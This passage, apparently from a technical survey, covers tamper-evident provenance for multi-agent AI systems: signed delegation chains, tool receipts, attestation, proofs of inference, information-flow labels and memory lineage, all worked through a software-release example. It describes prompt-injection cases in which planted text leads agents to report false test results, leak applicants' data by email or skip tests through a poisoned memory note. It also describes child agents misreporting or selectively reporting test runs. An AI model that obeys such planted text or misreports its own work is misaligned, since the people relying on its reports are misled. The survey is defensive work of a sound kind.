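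Liu and Yu's comparison correctly marks AIP as lacking a co-signature by the parent, but this may understate AIP's protection, because Prakash has each parent sign the block that names its child. A thief with only the subcontractor's key should therefore be unable to invent a hiring by the testing company. The main difference is that in AIP the parent signs before the work starts, so its signature doesn't cover the report. If the subcontractor has a valid token, the thief can use it until it expires and add a completion block with a false result. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour to limit this, since the first version has no working system for withdrawing keys.

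The completion block is optional, and Prakash calls it self-reported. A parent or an outside auditor can check the result and add a signature, but AIP doesn't require this. These checks and signatures would bring AIP close to the co-signed graph.

In Prakash's own tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempts across six categories of attack. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the categories but have no rule against the other two, which were exceeding the permitted number of hand-overs and leaving out the reason for a hand-over. The comparison therefore shows which rules AIP adds, but it gives little evidence of how AIP would withstand a determined attacker, and none of the six categories involved a stolen key.

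### A common log of agents' actions

A company can also publish its records to a shared log as it creates them. This approach is based on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates that lets anyone look for certificates an authority should not have issued. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents.

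In this design, an agent signs an entry for each action, containing its identifier, the time, the kind of action and a pointer to the previous entry. The log adds the entry to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the tree's current root. A separate proof server supplies inclusion proofs, which show that an entry is in the tree, and consistency proofs, which show that the log has added to an older version of the tree without changing or removing anything.

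An investigator can follow the pointers back and check each entry's signature and inclusion proof. Entries can also contain hashes of results. The worked example is an approval process for government cloud services, in which a scanning agent logs a hash of its scan report before a security officer signs off on it.

Only the acting agent signs an entry, so the log doesn't prove that the parent agreed. A thief with the subcontractor's key could add an entry that points to the testing company's request. But the entry would be public, and the thief could not insert it among last month's entries. The subcontractor might notice an entry it didn't make, and anyone who had saved an older signed root could show that the entry wasn't in the log when that root was signed. None of Liu and Yu's constructions protects against backdating in this way.

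The log's operator could cheat by showing one version of the tree to the software company and another to the investigator, each consistent on its own. *NovaFabric* (2026) guards against this with independent witnesses that co-sign each root before anyone accepts it. The drawback is that another set of organisations has to stay online.

### Choosing a scheme

| Scheme | What the signatures connect | Who must be reachable | What a thief can do with a stolen key |
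|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth nested actors | The names of past and present actors with a permission | The authorisation server, at each exchange | With the server's key, invent any chain |
| Signed linked list | Each output with its parent's record | No one besides the child's own signer | With a child's key, claim any parent |
| Co-signed graph | Each output with its parent's record and the parent's approval | The parent, once the child has an output | With a child's key, answer open requests but not invent a hiring |
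| *HDP* 0.1 | A person's approval with a list of intended actions | The issuer, when an agent adds a hop, unless the agent has its key | With the issuer's key, invent everything |
| AIP | Each permission with the parent that passed it on, and optionally a result | The website that publishes the agents' keys, for agents that use one | With a child's key, misuse its current permissions and report false results |
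| Common log | Each action with its place in a shared history | The log and the proof server | With an agent's key, add false entries but not alter old ones |

None of the newer schemes is in wide use. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, AIP's developer acknowledges that such approaches aren't yet mainstream.

If one company runs every agent, the linked list is probably enough, since a second signature from the same company adds little. For the release example, the co-signed graph is the better choice, perhaps together with AIP to limit what the subcontractor may do. The co-signed graph requires the parent to be online, but a coordinator waiting for a test report is normally running when the report arrives. The requirement is a problem for jobs that finish overnight, after the parent has shut down. The parent's company would then need a signing service that stays up and tracks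 which requests are still open.

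## Evidence of what the child agent actually ran

A child agent can report "212 tests run, 0 failed" when those tests never ran, even if the delegation chain is complete and the signatures are valid. Evidence of execution has to come from another source, such as the tool that did the work, the hardware it ran on or an outside observer. Someone can also repeat the work or check a mathematical proof that it was done.

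The child's own log is weak evidence of what it ran. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) have the user, the agent and the external service each record their own behaviour. They point out that an agent's record of itself is useful for monitoring but isn't enough on its own to give a third party evidence that the agent's side can't later deny.

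### Receipts signed by the tool

A child agent that tests software often sends its jobs to a test server, an ordinary program that loads the software, runs the tests and returns the result. If the server has its own signing key, it can issue a signed receipt for each job. The child never holds this key, so even if an instruction planted in a file makes it lie about the tests, it can't forge a receipt for them.

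*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which every service that an agent calls issues a signed receipt. The receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the status and the time. The service encrypts these details so that only the agent's owner can read them, signs the result, and posts it to a public log. The owner can collect receipts without relying on the agent or on the company that runs it. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the time to submit it to a real public log.

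Receipts shift trust from the child to the test server. A server that colludes with the testing company can sign a run that never happened. Figuera also warns that an agent that calls no service leaves no receipts, so it looks the same as an agent that did nothing. He adds that a log can return ten valid receipts while withholding ten others. These gaps matter most to an owner reconstructing everything an agent did. They matter less to the coordinator, which can require a receipt for this one test and refuse any report without one.

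The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera put Sello's adoption at zero in 2026.

A runtime can sign receipts for tools that don't sign their own. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime executes each tool call, signs a receipt and compares the model's later claims with it. In 1,800 constructed scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of misstated counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Basu inserted these errors, so the rates may differ for errors that models make on their own.

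Basu's receipts are of little use to another company, because the same secret key makes and checks them. The coordinator needs that key to check a receipt, and anyone who has it can forge one. The signature formula also omits the number of results, although Basu says that changing this number would invalidate the signature. To verify the number, a checker would have to recount the results from the tool's raw output, whose hash the signature does cover.

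### A receipt for the release example

A general receipt with a hash of the tool's input may not show that the testing agent tested the wrong version. If the agent tells the server to test the folder */work/release*, the input is only the folder's name, so the hash is the same whether the folder holds version 4.1 or 4.2. The test server therefore has to hash the files it loads. Sello allows such details in optional fields that each service defines.

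A receipt for the release would need roughly these execution fields:

| Execution field | Value in the example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The test server's name and software version | A result from some other tool |
| Program | SHA-256 hash of the copy that the server loaded | A test of version 4.1 |
| Test suite | SHA-256 hash of the test files | Failing tests that someone deleted beforehand |
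| Command and settings | The full command, with all its options | An option that skips the payment tests |
| Environment | Hash of the system image and supporting software | A run with a substitute for the real database |
| Execution status | Started, finished, exit code 0 | A run that crashed or never began |
| Result | 212 run, 0 failed, 0 skipped | A misquoted number, or skipped tests counted as passed |
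| Full output | SHA-256 hash of the test log | A log that someone edited later |
| Times | Started 10:31, finished 10:40 | A result from before the request |
| Request | The coordinator's request identifier and request hash | A genuine receipt for another job |

The child's signed output record then needs only one more field, the hash of this receipt. The coordinator's runtime checks both signatures and confirms that the program hash matches the version it intends to release, the suite hash matches the tests it asked for, and the counts in the sentence match those in the receipt. The software company needs to know the correct hashes beforehand, which is easy for a program it built itself but harder for a suite that the testing company keeps secret.

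The program that publishes version 4.2 could read the receipt instead of the child's sentence. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a general method in which each server signs an envelope that ties a returned value to the computation that produced it. The agent carries the envelope to the next server, which can check where the value came from without repeating the computation or trusting the agent. The publishing program could then accept "0 failed" only if the envelope shows that the test server returned it for the exact file about to be uploaded.

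The receipt still doesn't rule out selective reporting. If a test fails only sometimes, the testing agent can run the suite five times and pass on the one receipt that shows "0 failed". Detecting this requires a count of all the runs.

### Attestation of a protected environment

A testing company that runs its own test server can change the server's program to print "0 failed" for every customer and still sign valid receipts. Remote attestation makes this much harder. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner.

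The IETF's RATS architecture (RFC 9334) provides the usual vocabulary. The attester is the environment that produces signed evidence about itself. A verifier compares this evidence with expected values and with the manufacturer's statements about the hardware, called endorsements. A relying party, here the coordinator, acts on the verifier's result. The check takes five steps in the release example:

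1. The verifier sends the test server a fresh random number, so that an old answer won't pass.
2. The processor hashes the test server's program and configuration as they load. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The program creates a key pair inside the protected environment.
4. The hardware signs a statement, called a quote, that ties together the measurement, the new public key and the random number.
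5. The verifier checks the quote against the manufacturer's keys and compares the measurement with that of a program it has approved. It can then accept receipts signed with the new key.

The measurement covers what was loaded at the start, not the data the program reads afterwards. An unmodified test server will test version 4.1 if someone puts 4.1 in the folder, so the receipt still needs the program hash. A test server also has to run the software it is testing. If it doesn't isolate that software from itself, malicious code in version 4.2 could alter the test results in memory while the measurement remains correct.

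Attesting the child's own runtime would help even less, because a planted comment reaches the model as ordinary input and leaves the measurement unchanged. Attesting the test server makes more sense, since it has a narrow job that an outsider can inspect. Someone must still inspect it, because a measurement identifies a program but not what the program does. Each software update also changes the measurement and requires a new approval.

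The coordinator must also trust the manufacturer's root keys and firmware, and the hardware's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Song adds that attesting a whole model requires particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. An ordinary test suite needs only a suitable CPU, so this restriction may not affect the release example.

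### Running the work again

The software company can check the report most directly by running the 212 tests itself. It then doesn't have to trust the testing company, but it needs the program, the test suite, a similar environment, and the time and computing power for another full run. If it did this for every report, it would have little reason to hire a testing agent.

Repeating a random sample of test runs takes less work than repeating all of them. If the company repeats a randomly chosen tenth of the runs, a testing company that invents twenty reports has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping every check, but a single invented report has a 90% chance. Random checks are therefore better at catching repeated cheating than at protecting one important release. A mismatch does not necessarily mean the report was invented, because some tests fail intermittently, and a database or website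 may have changed between the two runs.

Repetition can also be used to check agents whose tool calls the runtime can't observe. Basu's system fetches the web pages that such an agent cites and repeats its deterministic calculations. It caught 78.4% of invented web addresses, and the checks added 200 to 500 milliseconds.

Repeating the model's work is harder than repeating the tests. A computer rounds its intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the GPU's software and on how many other requests the GPU is handling at once. The small difference can change which token the model chooses, even if it always picks the most likely one. One changed token then changes every later token (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*).

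Some methods compare traces of the model's internal calculations instead of its words, and allow for small numerical differences. According to Song, these methods work well when the checker has the model's weights, the full context and the random seed, but a customer of a closed model has none of these. Even an exact match would show only that this model, given this context, writes "212 tests run, 0 failed", so someone who wants to know whether the tests passed should rerun them.

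### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets someone check that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt, without running the model again. Solberg's system, Sable, first converts the model to use only whole numbers, so that every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to the model's weights. After the model replies, the prover commits to every intermediate value of the calculation and shows that these values satisfy the equations of every layer. The checker tests the equations at random points that the prover couldn't know in advance, where false values would almost certainly fail.

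Proofs of this kind have become much faster. In a test by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the 2024 system *zkLLM* took 388.3 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a calculation over 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion parameters. Anthropic used a system called FlashProve to prove the calculations of the largest model in these reports, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg gives figures for FlashProve in a comparison with his own system.

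| System | Model | Reported proving time | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkLLM* | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds | Fixes no exact whole-number version of the model that a provider would serve |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 | Doesn't hide the weights, so it suits openly published models |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in windows of 1,024 tokens | By default, checks only the one token that follows each window |
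| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 seconds | By default, tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the computation |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof for that length takes 19 seconds to check and is 134.8 MiB, far larger than the report it accompanies. The whole-number version is a slightly different model, and its most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in one text collection.

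To leave the production model unchanged, Song checks random samples of its ordinary calculations. This avoids the conversion to whole numbers, but small amounts of cheating can pass. A provider can lower the limit from one half to a tenth, but this raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 in the version that anyone can check.

None of these systems would detect a false report caused by a planted comment, because the model did compute the report from its context. Basu makes this objection to proofs of inference in general, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of external tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next protects. A proof does help a customer who paid for an expensive model and suspects that the testing company used a cheap one.

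A proof could also complement a tool receipt. The receipt would show that the test server returned a certain result, and the proof would show that the model wrote its report with that result in its context. For a one-line report, the proof would hardly be worth producing, because comparing the report's numbers with the receipt's is much easier.

### A third party that observes the calls

An outside observer can record tool calls when the tool can't sign its own receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) places a proxy in a separate process between the agent and its tools. For each call, the proxy signs a receipt with the arguments, a hash of the output and the time. Separate fields record whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, so a failed test can't be mistaken for one that never started.

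The value of this receipt depends on who operates the proxy. If the testing company does, the coordinator must still trust the testing company, though the child can no longer forge the record. Figuera describes a product called Pipelock, whose developers distinguish signing inside the agent's process, by a separate program that the operator runs, and by an independent witness. They had shipped only the second and listed the third as planned. An independent witness would see the customer's test data, and it would miss any call that the testing company routed around it.

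Model vendors are well placed to observe requests for tool calls, and two of them already sign part of what they see. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning blocks, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. When a customer sends the blocks back, the vendor's own service checks the signatures to detect alterations. The coordinator can't use these signatures as independent evidence, and a signed request for a test doesn't prove that the test server ran it.

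### Call histories in token billing

Observation works better when the parties want different things. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) study bills for language models, where the user wants to pay less and the provider wants to earn more. The agent's runtime makes the calls, and a broker chooses a provider for each one. A broker could charge for one genuine call twice and leave out another, and every receipt would still be valid and the total would still add up.

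Their protocol, TokenProv, works as follows:

1. The user signs an authorisation that sets the permitted providers and models and limits the number of calls, the tokens and the spending.
2. The runtime signs an entry for every attempted call, and the broker signs an entry for its choice of provider. Each entry refers to earlier ones, back to the user's authorisation. Each attempt must end exactly once, as succeeded, failed or aborted.
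3. At each hand-over, the sender signs and the receiver countersigns, so both hold proof that the call changed hands.
4. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts, the charge and a commitment to the result.
5. An auditor matches the calls that providers accepted with the receipts on the bill, one to one, and recalculates the total.

With *c* for the details of a hand-over and a commitment to its contents, the two signatures in step 3 are

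*s*_sender = Sign(*sk*_sender, *c*)

*s*_receiver = Sign(*sk*_receiver, (*c*, *s*_sender))

This pair exists before the work is done, unlike a co-signed edge between output records. Either party can keep its copy and send it directly to the auditor, so a provider that wants to be paid can reveal a call that the broker left off the bill.

In tests with five models, users waited 54 to 66 milliseconds per request for the protocol's own work, and each request involved eight model calls. Throughput was between 94.4% and 107.4% of that without the protocol. The values above 100% reflect variation on shared GPUs, since a security protocol doesn't make a model faster. The evidence took up about 140 KiB per request.

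These tests used signed receipts alone, so the token counts depended on trusting the provider. The design also allows a provider to back its counts with an attested environment or a cryptographic proof. Du and colleagues measured proofs, and postponing them until an audit cut the protocol's immediate work for eight calls from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. But those proofs covered only the arithmetic of the bill, not the model's computation. The attestation test measured only signing with a protected key on a laptop, which added 0.229 milliseconds. Proving that the provider generated the tokens would take much longer.

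The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds in which the attacker could produce valid signatures. A simpler comparison system that also checked hand-overs and matched receipts did equally well, so most of the protection in this test probably came from the matching. But when the runtime and broker colluded to hide calls, the auditor accepted all 500 falsified histories. The two-sided records work only if someone with a copy has a reason to produce it.

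The same idea could expose selective reporting in the release example. Suppose an independent operator runs the test server and charges the testing company for each run, and both sign every hand-over. If the testing agent ran the suite five times and reported only the run without failures, the operator would have countersigned records of all five and a good reason to keep them. An auditor who requested those records would find the other four runs. The operator also has an incentive to bill for runs that never happened, so attestation or occasional repeat runs would make its count more credible. If the testing company owned the server, no party would have an opposing interest, and the missing runs could stay hidden.

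### Summaries and judgements

Some tasks have no test server. Suppose the coordinator asks a child to read 300 customer complaints and summarise them, and the child returns "Customers are mostly worried about payments". A receipt from the complaints database can show that the child retrieved all 300, but no tool can sign the summary, because the child wrote it without using a tool to compute it.

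Basu has the model label each claim in its answer by source. A count from a tool is direct output, which the runtime can compare with a receipt. A statement that a customer seems worried is an inference, and the system checks only that the complaints behind it exist. A claim with no source is ungrounded. In Basu's tests, models failed to add these labels in about 8% to 15% of responses, depending on the model. A model could also label a guess as an inference.

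*Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports the integrity of a record separately from whether the evidence supports the claim. For the summary of complaints, this means a program can check that the complaints are authentic and complete, and then a person or a second model has to read a sample and decide whether "mostly" is fair. Receipts make this easier because the reader can be sure of having the same complaints that the child received.

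A judgement such as "version 4.2 is ready for release" leaves even less to check. Receipts can show which test results and complaints the child agent consulted, which may reveal that it never opened the payment tests. But two competent engineers could read all the same evidence and disagree about whether to release.

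## Following an output after the parent has read and rewritten it

Customers see the release note, but not the testing agent's report or the test server's receipt. A model wrote the note after reading the report and several other texts. Hashes and signatures can prove that the report is genuine, but not that the model based the note on it.

### Why the hash stops helping

Suppose the note-writing agent has four texts in its context: the test report, the developers' list of changes, a summary of customer complaints, and the release note for version 4.1, which serves as a pattern. It writes four sentences:

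1. "Version 4.2 fixes the crash on the payment page."
2. "All 212 tests passed."
3. "We recommend this version to all customers."
4. "Thank you for your patience."

The testing company signed the hash of "212 tests run, 0 failed". Any rewording changes the hash, including summarising the report, shortening it or merging it with the complaints. Comparing the hashes therefore can't show whether the model reworded the report or invented sentence 2. The rewording may also have changed the meaning. If the test program counts skipped tests among the 212, the report can be accurate while sentence 2 is false.

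The other sentences are harder to trace. Sentence 1 probably comes from the list of changes, but the complaints mention the same crash. Sentence 3 shares no distinctive words with the report. The model may have written it because no tests failed, or because the note for version 4.1 ended the same way. Sentence 4 may be a response to the complaints or ordinary politeness. The model computes every word from all four texts, and the runtime observes only the model's input and output.

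The runtime can sign a record of the note and the hashes of all four inputs. An auditor can then confirm that the model had the genuine report in its context, but the record doesn't show which inputs each sentence of the note is based on.

A program can still trace text that the parent quotes exactly. If the note contains "212 tests run, 0 failed" word for word, and the record gives its position, a program can cut out those 23 bytes, hash them and find the testing company's signed record. The software company could guarantee an exact quotation by having ordinary code insert the test result into the note. That wouldn't help with the recommendation in sentence 3. A genuine quotation can also be used misleadingly, as in "The payment page is safe: 212 tests run, 0 failed" when none of the tests covers payments.

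### Using, deriving, depending and supporting

Wang and colleagues distinguish four relations that people may mean when they say a note is "based on" a report.

| Relation | Question about the release note | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Did the model have the report in its context? | Read the runtime's log |
| Derive | Is "All 212 tests passed" a reworked version of the report? | Compare the two texts, unless ordinary code did the copying and logged it |
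| Depend on | Would the note have recommended version 4.2 without the report? | Replay the run without the report, or track the flow of information |
| Support | Does the report justify the recommendation? | Have a person or a model read both and judge |

Only the first relation is always in the runtime's own log. That log can't establish dependence or support, but it narrows down which texts could have shaped the note, because a text can do so only if it reached the model, directly or through another text.

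Suppose the testing agent tested version 4.1 by mistake. Sentence 2 derives from its report, and a replay shows that the model would not have recommended the release without the report. The report therefore influenced the note, but a test of version 4.1 doesn't support a claim about version 4.2. Wang and colleagues call a claim that derives from a source but isn't supported by it an attributable hallucination. Conversely, a load test in the company's archive could support the recommendation even though no agent opened it.

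Replay can miss an influence when either of two inputs would have been enough to produce the same output. If the report and the old note would each have led the model to recommend the release, removing only one doesn't change the recommendation. An investigator would have to remove both to detect their influence.

### Labels that cover everything the parent has read

The cautious response is to treat everything the parent writes as touched by everything it has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to each piece of data and combine labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

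label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)

With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the join is untrusted if any input is. A more informative label lists everyone who could have written part of the data, and the join combines these lists. Costa and colleagues join the labels of everything in the model's context because nobody can follow labels precisely through a language model.

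In the release example, the labels spread like this:

| Step | What happens | Possible writers in the label | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator reads the release manager's request | Release manager | Yes |
| 2 | The coordinator reads the test report | The above and the testing company | No |
| 3 | The coordinator reads the complaints | The above and customers | No |
| 4 | The coordinator prompts the note-writing agent, which reads the list of changes | The above and outside contributors to the program | No |
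| 5 | The note-writing agent reads the old release note and writes the new one | The above and the marketing department | No |

All four sentences now have the same five possible writers, so the testing company is listed as a possible writer of "Thank you for your patience". The label is still correct, and if every source was labelled correctly, an auditor can use it to rule out anyone who isn't on the list. But it no longer helps explain any particular sentence, and the two-valued label stopped distinguishing anything at step 2.

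This causes trouble in practice. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that its agent framework includes labels of this kind as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). A developer can block a tool from running once the agent has read anything untrusted. If the software company blocked its publishing tool this way, the coordinator could never publish a release, because it always reads an outside test report first. Microsoft acknowledges that one untrusted item leaves the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it, and is considering labels that apply to single messages.

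Costa and colleagues also describe a more selective method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It estimates which messages influenced a response, generates the response again from only those messages, and gives the new response the labels of those messages. The estimate doesn't have to be perfect, because the new response cannot contain anything from messages the model didn't receive the second time.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the deciding model

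Labels spread less if the model that decides what to do never reads the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues built a system called Fides that works this way:

1. When a tool returns a result, the runtime compares its label with the label of the conversation. If adding the result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
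2. The model can pass the variable to another tool by name, and the runtime fills in the content when it calls that tool.
3. If the model needs to know something about the content, it asks a quarantined model, which has no tools. The runtime can force the answer into a fixed form, such as yes or no.
4. Before any consequential action, the runtime checks the labels of the action and its arguments against a policy.

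Passing a report by name also helps with provenance, because the report reaches the next tool byte for byte and its hash still matches the testing company's record. A summary by the quarantined model has a different hash, but its label covers only the texts that went into it.

The fixed form limits what a planted instruction can achieve, since a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may accept such an answer even if it comes from untrusted text. But the answer can still be wrong. If the report falsely claims that no tests failed, the quarantined model will read it accurately and answer "no" when asked whether any did.

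Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. With policy checks off, hiding text behind variables reduced task success by 6.3% compared with an ordinary agent. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The ordinary agent does worse under the checks because the runtime blocks its actions once its context becomes untrusted. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every planted instruction in the benchmark.

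CaMeL, a related design, has the deciding model write a complete program before it sees any data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, the planning model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which values each value depends on, and can check policies at each tool call. In the release example, the program might be:

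```
report = testing_agent("Test version 4.2")
failed = quarantined_model("How many tests failed?", report)
if failed == 0:
    publish("4.2")
```

The program's third line makes it explicit that publication depends on the report. An instruction hidden in the report can't add a step that emails the source code to a stranger, but it can make the quarantined model return 0, which causes the program to publish a broken version. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, since the plan already contained that branch.

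### What happens when the parent passes the text on

CaMeL was designed to protect a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when a parent rewrites one child's output for another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

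The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The summary's untrusted label was lost in the handoff, and the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted. Its planning model read the instruction planted in the summary and added a step that emailed the data.

The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction, and the variables keep their labels when they reach the child. In the release example, the coordinator would send the instruction "Write a release note from the attached report" with the report as a variable. The note-writing agent's planning model wouldn't see the report's text, and the report's label would still name the testing company.

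Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 multi-agent tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across all five models and 0.85 for the strongest two. One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs the exact format in advance. The researchers had to add these formats to all the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

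On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Since CaMeL in each agent already stopped nearly all of them, the benchmark gives only slight evidence of how much multi-CaMeL adds. The better argument for multi-CaMeL is that the rule on instructions closes the gap whatever the planted text contains. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed.

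This restriction is probably worth accepting for a coordinator that only has to fetch a test result and publish a version. It suits a release note less well, because someone has to weigh the report against the complaints. The quarantined model could write the whole note, but the note's label would then list every text the model received.

### A statistical mark for each agent

A mark in the wording itself can survive when someone copies text out of the system without its labels. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, which gives each agent a secret key and uses it to slightly bias the agent's choice of words.

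Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tracing system changes these scores in four steps:

1. It shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text.
2. It adds a small pattern of increases and decreases, which also depends on the key.
3. It restores the original order.
4. The model picks its next token from the changed scores.

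Each change is too small for a reader to notice, but over many tokens the agent picks favoured tokens more often than chance would predict. An auditor who has all the keys repeats the shuffle for each token *j* and looks up the value *x*ⱼ(*a*) that agent *a*'s pattern gives it. The auditor then averages these values over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

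The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. To find where one agent's text ends and the next begins, the auditor measures the leading agent's margin over the runner-up in each window and keeps a running total of how far these margins depart from their mean. A large enough total marks a border. The auditor then assigns each segment to the agent that dominates it.

Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, star or tree. All the agents used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the window was 64 tokens. Each of the nine combinations of agent count and layout had 484 samples.

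| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 81.8% to 86.7% |
| Two older watermarking methods, with one key per agent | 74.4% to 84.2% |
| Language models that read the unmarked text | 19.2% to 32.1% |

The new method beat the better of the two older methods by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the arrangement. The comparison with ordinary reading is more striking, but all the agents ran on the same model and may have written in a similar style. The marks caused no significant change in accuracy on 200 arithmetic and school mathematics problems. Adding keys of agents that hadn't taken part lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in a test with four real agents and twelve registered keys.

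Rewriting weakens the mark. Nian and colleagues translated marked text into French or Chinese and back, and gave the auditor the true borders between agents. Accuracy fell by 2.4% with French and 5.3% with Chinese. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced it by 5.6%. They didn't test free paraphrasing by another language model, which is what a parent agent usually does, but they acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the mark.

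When the note-writing agent turns the testing agent's report into the release note's "All 212 tests passed", its model generates every token anew, so the sentence carries that model's mark. An auditor would correctly attribute the sentence to the note-writing agent but learn nothing about the testing agent, because the method identifies which agent wrote the words and not where the information came from. The method suits a long report that a parent has assembled by pasting together its children's sections. The testing agent's one-line report, at perhaps ten tokens, would be too short for a 64-token window even if the parent copied it exactly.

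The method also requires control over token generation. A company that runs its own open model can change the scores, but one that rents a model through an ordinary web interface usually needs the vendor to do it. As with Basu's receipts, anyone who can check the marks can also forge them. Nian and colleagues assume that all the agents cooperate, and leave deliberate removal and forgery out of scope.

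### Text that returns from memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an output can influence work that starts months later. Suppose the coordinator reads a contributor's comment that the payment tests are unreliable, and stores the note "Payment tests can be skipped". When it prepares version 4.3, it retrieves this note and tells the testing agent to skip those tests. The comment is no longer in the context, and the note looks like the coordinator's own view.

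A valid signature would only strengthen that impression, because the coordinator's runtime did write the note. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore signs each stored note together with a list of its parents, the earlier texts that were in the model's context when it wrote the note. An append-only log makes later changes detectable. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly it influenced the note.

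Every entry has a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). For a new note *c* with parents *p*, weights *w* and a threshold *τ*, the risk level *r* is

*r*(*c*) = max { *r*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

The note inherits the risk of its most dangerous parent, counting only parents whose weight exceeds the threshold. When the agent later requests a sensitive action, such as sending an email, a program checks the stored notes behind the request and can refuse it if their risk is too high. The agent may still use the note for harmless purposes.

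Everything then depends on the weights. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set them:

- Give every text in the context a weight of 1, which is coarse labelling again.
- Ask a second language model to score each parent's influence, though a planted instruction might deceive this model too.
- Measure how much attention the writing model paid to each parent, which requires access to the model's internals.

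A low threshold makes the labels spread until most notes count as risky, and a high one lets dangerous text through. In one simulation, the first rewriting has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 30% less than the one before, so the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 excludes that last link, which leaves the note with no parent above the threshold, and the system trusts such notes by default. Ouyang and Hou conclude that, in this simulation, a system where five rewritings are expected needs a threshold of 0.1 or less. A deployer can also make the system distrust such notes by default, but this causes more false alarms.

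MemLineage's clearest test has an agent summarise an outside vendor's document and store the summary in one session, then retrieve only the summary and try to send an email in the next. A system that checked only signatures classed the summary as trusted and sent the email. MemLineage kept the link between the summary and the document, and blocked the email. Simple coarse labelling also blocked it, so the test shows that recording a summary's sources is useful, but not that weighting those sources adds anything.

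That test followed a fixed script. In live runs with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without any defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email.

MemLineage doesn't establish whether the payment tests are unreliable. If the coordinator had stored the contributor's original comment along with its own note, a person could at least read the comment before anyone skips the tests.

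## Engineering obstacles in agent frameworks

The code for signed records is short, and signing and checking take only milliseconds. Most of the work lies elsewhere, because other software reformats text on the way, children vanish within seconds, and a parent may have shut down when someone needs its signature. In the release example, the hand-over would look roughly like this:

```
# Testing company's runtime
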